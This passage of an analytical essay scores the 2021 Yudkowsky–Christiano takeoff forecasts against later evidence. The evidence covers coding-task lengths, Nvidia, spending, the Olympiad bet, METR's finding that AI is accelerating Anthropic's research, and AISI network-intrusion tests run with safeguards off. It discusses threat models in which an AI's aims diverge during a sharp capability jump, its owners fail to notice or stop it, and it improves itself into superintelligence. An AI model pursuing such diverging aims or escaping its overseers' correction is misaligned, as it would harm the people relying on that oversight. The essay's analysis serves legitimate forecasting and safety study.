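| Revenue from tools like Codex starts below $10 million a year and then doubles every year | Christiano, September 2021 | Far too low |
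| Nvidia loses its markup, and its shares trail those of other AI companies | Christiano, September 2021 | Wrong |
| AI research and hardware attract trillions of dollars a year | Christiano expected it and Yudkowsky thought it nearly ruled out, September 2021 | Hundreds of billions a year and rising |
| World output grows 10 percent in one year before any catastrophe | Christiano, September 2021 | Not so far |
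| World output stays on trend until the world abruptly ends | Yudkowsky, September 2021 | On trend so far |
| An AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Christiano 8 percent, Yudkowsky at least 16 percent, November 2021 | Happened in July 2025 |

### Coding assistants

OpenAI released Codex, a program for writing code, about a month before Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed it in September 2021. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and he expected more jumps. Christiano replied that it was still not useful. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would make programmers much faster well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

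The newsletter Understanding AI gives figures for the period that followed, showing how long a human programmer would need for the hardest software tasks each model can complete.

| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

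The length doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is much closer to Christiano's picture than to a long wait followed by one leap, though the steps were bigger than "slightly less crappy" suggests.

Programmers did not immediately work faster as AI systems became able to complete longer tasks. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested that later models did make programmers materially faster. The real gain was probably larger than the measured one, because the later trial missed many of the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most.

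Christiano's revenue forecast was much too low. Under it, annual revenue from Codex and its successors would have doubled every year, from $10 million in 2021 to $160 million in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its coding tool alone was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025.

Revenue growth also sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing steadily at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at about tenfold, and the total accelerated as Anthropic made up more of it. Hanson's sum of exponentials works the same way. Suppose one company has 90 percent of the revenue and keeps growing 3.5-fold a year,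 while the other has 10 percent and keeps growing tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Yudkowsky had said he might accept a bet in which Christiano took his own forecast for Codex and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else". Yudkowsky would have won, but the outcome is only weak evidence for his view, because he had also said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if every programmer adopted it within two. The income grew steeply but did not leap from nothing, and Christiano had said that such a leap would surprise him.

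### Nvidia and AI spending

Christiano's clearest mistake was about Nvidia. He thought rivals would compete away the roughly tenfold markup on its AI chips, and predicted its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He suggested the chip manufacturer TSMC for comparison. He had already lost money on this idea over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia rose 70 percent. He said the loss made him like the bet even more.

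Over the next four years, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold, while TSMC's slightly more than doubled. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65 percent to about 75 percent. Across the whole company, prices therefore rose from nearly three times cost to four times, whereas Christiano had expected them to fall.

This matters because his case for a gradual takeoff relies on competition to keep any one company from getting far ahead. The market for AI chips became one of the most valuable in the world, and the leading company kept its lead for years. That doesn't show that an AI developer could do the same, since chips are slow to design and manufacture and an AI model may be easier to copy. Yudkowsky deserves little credit, though, because he made no forecast of his own.

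Christiano did better on investment. He expected annual spending on AI research and the hardware for it to reach trillions of dollars, funded partly by soaring share prices and partly by trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He could imagine exceptions, such as a chatbot that persuaded hundreds of millions of people to give away their income, but he thought regulators would block most ways for AI to earn that much.

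Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on data centres, and early in 2026 they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year. They would have spent some of this without AI, and the total is still short of trillions. But it is already far more than the roughly $110 billion that Christiano estimated for all AI and computer hardware research in 2021, although his estimate covered research rather than buildings and chips. Spending also rose over several years, not in the one-year jump to $1 trillion that Christiano had said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

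Some of the 2021 examples were too extreme to test anything. Yudkowsky had suggested that ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or a single model costing $10 trillion to train, would be more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was. Christiano answered that he didn't expect many such programmers either, and that people would face the dangers of AI well before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model.

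### World output

According to the International Monetary Fund, world output grew a little over 3 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano thought a year of 10 percent growth before any catastrophe was "very likely", but he gave no date and warned that such a year might come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth that only made up for the pandemic. That was sensible, since output rose more than 6 percent in 2021 after shrinking in 2020.

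Both views allow ordinary growth at this stage. Yudkowsky expected it to last until the end, and called world output one of the smoothest measures he knew (Christiano and colleagues). Christiano expected it to last until AI could replace a large share of human work. Growth figures will distinguish the two views only if AI becomes far more powerful and growth still does not speed up.

### The Olympiad bet

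The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, of which the third and sixth are usually the hardest. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold under normal time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8 percent at the time. Christiano also put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years at less than 4 percent.

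In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results on the International Math Olympiad. Each system solved five of the six problems within the time limits and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. People had to decide whether this counted, because the contest rules that Christiano and Yudkowsky had started from required the AI's code to be public before the first day, a requirement Yudkowsky had called a foolish obstacle. Christiano also noted, on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the two of them had sometimes given the deadline as "by the end of 2025" and sometimes as "before the 2025 contest". The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

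Christiano's other forecast held. No AI solved the hardest problem in those years, although the 2024 case depends on how he had defined it. He had specified that the third problem would count as the hardest if it was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and the sixth was in algebra. The 2024 problems met both conditions, so the third counted, and DeepMind's systems did not solve it. They did solve the sixth, which only five contestants solved. In 2025 the sixth problem counted, and neither gold-level system solved it.

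Yudkowsky gained one "bit" of credit by winning, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano agreed with commenters that readers might reasonably adjust by less, because both men had thought about the question for only a few hours. Several commenters had given the event a higher probability than Yudkowsky did, including one who gave 30 percent.

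Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because he would take it as evidence that the pace of progress depends on engineering effort rather than on slow, steady improvement with size. But he also explained why the bet was a poor test of whether progress is smooth. His view had always allowed jumps in neglected areas, and few people had invested in programs that prove theorems. There was also no trend to extend, and the contest had little economic importance.

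How the result came about is at least as informative as its date. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. By April 2024, a combination of programs could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. So there were clear precursors, as Christiano would expect. One commenter, who had helped judge a similar contest, had warned that a collection of special-purpose solvers might win gold in a lucky year without much general ability. But the 2025 winners were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that methods would prove more general than people thought.

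### AI that speeds up AI research

In their September 2021 log, Christiano also forecast that AI would double the speed of AI research as a whole before any takeoff. A narrow program that helped lay out a chip and saved researchers some time would not count.

METR published the first detailed outside evidence in November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help, according to Lorica's *AI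 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the rate without it would have been about 1.18, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

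METR's estimate warrants caution because other reasonable analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its judgement.

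The blogger nostalgebraist, on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), questions whether AI assistance caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale training of models to reason through problems before answering, and hardly anyone thought AI assistance was responsible. Anthropic had no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration could be the same one-time gain, arriving later. The lower figure for all companies together fits this explanation. METR itself thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

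If a new training method raised the rate of progress once, the scores should then climb along a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. The scores nostalgebraist cites look roughly straight on either side of each break, but there are few data points, and another year of results would be much more convincing.

If METR is even roughly right, this result fits Christiano's forecast better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually, before anything dramatic happened. When he described AI doing all of that research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that comes after the end of the world. Yudkowsky had guessed that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement for only about a month, or possibly an hour, before becoming great at it. AI seems to have been useful in research, but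 far from self-sufficient, for many months. Yudkowsky's view still allows a sudden change when AI no longer needs people, but his claim that the useful stage before then would be negligible has lost some support.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year, which led several forecasters to expect the next stages soon. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The shrinking doubling times in Christiano's 2021 model also add up to a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their group's scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. All of them now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers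 in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion but lists ways it could prove wrong, including unnoticed bottlenecks and companies choosing to stop.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for this kind of progress, which is met if AI has made, or is expected to make, progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already passed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

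These forecasts are awkward for Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which requires world output to complete a four-year doubling before it doubles in a single year. Output will have grown only about 6 percent over 2025 and 2026 together, so to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028 it would have to grow about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If AI did transform the economy in those two years, output would therefore probably double within a single year first. The takeoff would then count as fast under his definition, even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly throughout.

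Yudkowsky had asked Christiano about nearly this case in 2021. He imagined things feeling crazy in the AI field in 2025 and the world ending less than four years later, well before the economy doubled. Christiano answered that in that case some of his important assumptions would have failed, and he would no longer put much trust in his own forecast. One of those assumptions was that AI would have time to spread through industry before it took over research. On the evidence so far, AI is changing research much sooner than total output.

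### Sudden success on a hard test

Averages over many tests can hide abrupt changes on individual ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026 a model completed one of these attacks for the first time, on a small, weakly defended network. By December two models had broken into AISI's hardest network, which has stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's December 2026 report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network.

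Steady improvement can produce a change from complete failure to complete success that looks like a discontinuity. Suppose an attack has twenty steps and fails if any one of them fails.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all twenty |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A model that improves from 80 percent to 99.9 percent reliability on each step of a long task can go from almost never completing the task to almost always completing it. Real attacks are less rigid because a model can retry a step or find another route, but success on long tasks still tends to depend on reliability in this way. One would need to know how far GPT-5.6 Sol usually got to tell whether the underlying ability jumped.

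The result is therefore compatible with both views. Christiano expects smooth improvement in ability but has always allowed that a single system can suddenly begin to work. The result also illustrates a practical problem Yudkowsky kept raising, that nobody can tell from a smooth curve where on it the dangerous abilities will appear. A security official who looked only at completed attacks would have seen none from GPT-5.6 Sol on this network and total success from its successor.

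### The argument from evolution since 2022

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares put the comparison with human evolution to a new use in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected some AI's abilities to suddenly start working far outside the situations it had trained on, as human intelligence did when it moved from hunting to physics. He called this the "sharp left turn". His main worry was that the system's good behaviour would not carry over as well. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but humans never came to want that above all else, and they invented contraception. The argument depends on abilities carrying over to new situations faster than good aims do. The speed of takeoff matters mainly because a sudden change would leave little time to correct the aims.

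The researcher Quintin Pope answered in 2023 with *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argued that selection adjusts genes slowly, over generations, while an animal learns an enormous amount in one lifetime and nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. In his account, human progress sped up dramatically because culture let people pass on much of what they learned, so it could accumulate.

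Pope argued that AI training has no comparable waste to remove. Training does the learning directly, by adjusting the network itself, and developers can copy the result. Today's models are also trained on much of human culture. His account is closer to Hanson's than to Christiano's, because it attributes the human jump more to the sharing of knowledge than to a change in what selection rewarded. It persuasively explains why that jump was so large, but AI may still have a smaller version of the same problem, since a deployed model usually does not retain what it worked out in one conversation for the next.

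Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff. He accepted that AI might speed up AI research, but he thought people should argue for that directly instead of inferring it from hominid evolution. METR's evidence concerns whether AI speeds up AI research, so it can support a fast takeoff without strengthening the hominid analogy.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, defended something close to the original foom in his 2025 series *Foom & Doom*. He thinks superintelligence will come from a fairly simple learning algorithm, similar to the one the human cortex uses, rather than from language models. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with essentially the same brains and without anyone to teach them. To Byrnes, this shows that such an algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet. Once someone does, he expects that turning a system that seems unimportant into one far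 beyond human ability will take at most about thirty person-years of further work, which a small group could finish before the wider world noticed.

Byrnes's view makes few claims about language models, so the record of 2022 to 2026 doesn't refute it but does little to support it. He also has to account for the help that language models now give researchers. If the models make research twice as fast, they may shorten the search for the algorithm he has in mind and give an advantage to the large companies that have the best models. This objection matters less if the models can contribute little to truly new ideas.

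In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use evolution to argue about motives. Selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people later invented sweeteners that provide none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI equally strange preferences, which nobody could predict from what the training rewarded. The book's central argument requires AI to become much more capable than humanity, but not within hours, so it depends less on the hominid analogy as evidence about speed than Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate did.

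### The argument from growth since 2022

Hanson returned to the subject in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, in the Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* He still thought foom required an unlikely combination of events. An AI would have to find a way to improve itself that was far better than anyone else's methods, worked across a wide range of tasks, and kept working through an enormous increase in ability. Its owners would also have to miss what was happening, or fail to stop it, while its aims changed for the worse.

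METR's evidence covers only part of this. AI seems to be improving AI across a wide range of tasks, but it works alongside a large staff who know about it, and several companies are doing the same thing. This resembles Hanson's picture of an industry improving its own tools more than it resembles a single program rewriting itself in secret. However, Anthropic's redactions show that a leading company can keep its most useful findings from the public for at least a while, and Hanson's forecast of widely shared gains depends on such findings leaking.

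Economists and forecasters have meanwhile built models that use the mathematics of economic growth, as Hanson did, but apply it to AI that improves its own software, as Yudkowsky wanted. In 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published several such models. They assume that AI does all the research and that hardware stays fixed. The main quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

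If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. But ideas also get harder to find, and each doubling of software requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time for each doubling therefore changes by this factor:

next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and when r is below 1, progress slows down. If the first doubling takes three months, the results are:

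| r | Each doubling time compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The threshold at r = 1 resembles the one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, but crossing it makes little difference at first. For a range of values on either side of it, progress takes months or years, so a gentle takeoff looks much less like the "keyhole" he described in 2008.

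In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central estimate for r of about 1.2 and assumed that software would eventually reach physical limits. They gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. On these odds, a very fast takeoff is quite possible, but a takeoff within days is unlikely. The odds depend on guesses about r beyond the range anyone has observed, and extending the hominid record past the human level has the same weakness.

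In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) then asked what METR's findings imply for this model. He broke the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort makes AI better still. He thought the first link was much stronger than he had previously believed, because a moderate improvement in models had apparently brought a large increase in useful labour.

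He changed his mind less about the second link. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and some economists had expected a shortage of it to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. A doubling of speed rules out the most extreme version of that objection, but the shortage could still appear later, when AI supplies far more labour and the number of chips has hardly changed. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, which better researchers alone cannot make cheaper.

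The third link looked slightly stronger to Davidson, since some recent progress seems to have come from improvements that were easier to find than expected. He noted that the less AI assistance explains the recent acceleration, the more this link has to explain. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, for example, there is less evidence that AI is doing useful research but more evidence that research effort produces large gains. Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research was probably much closer than he had thought. He raised his probability of an intelligence explosion only moderately, because a process can double in speed while people are still involved and then slow down after they leave.
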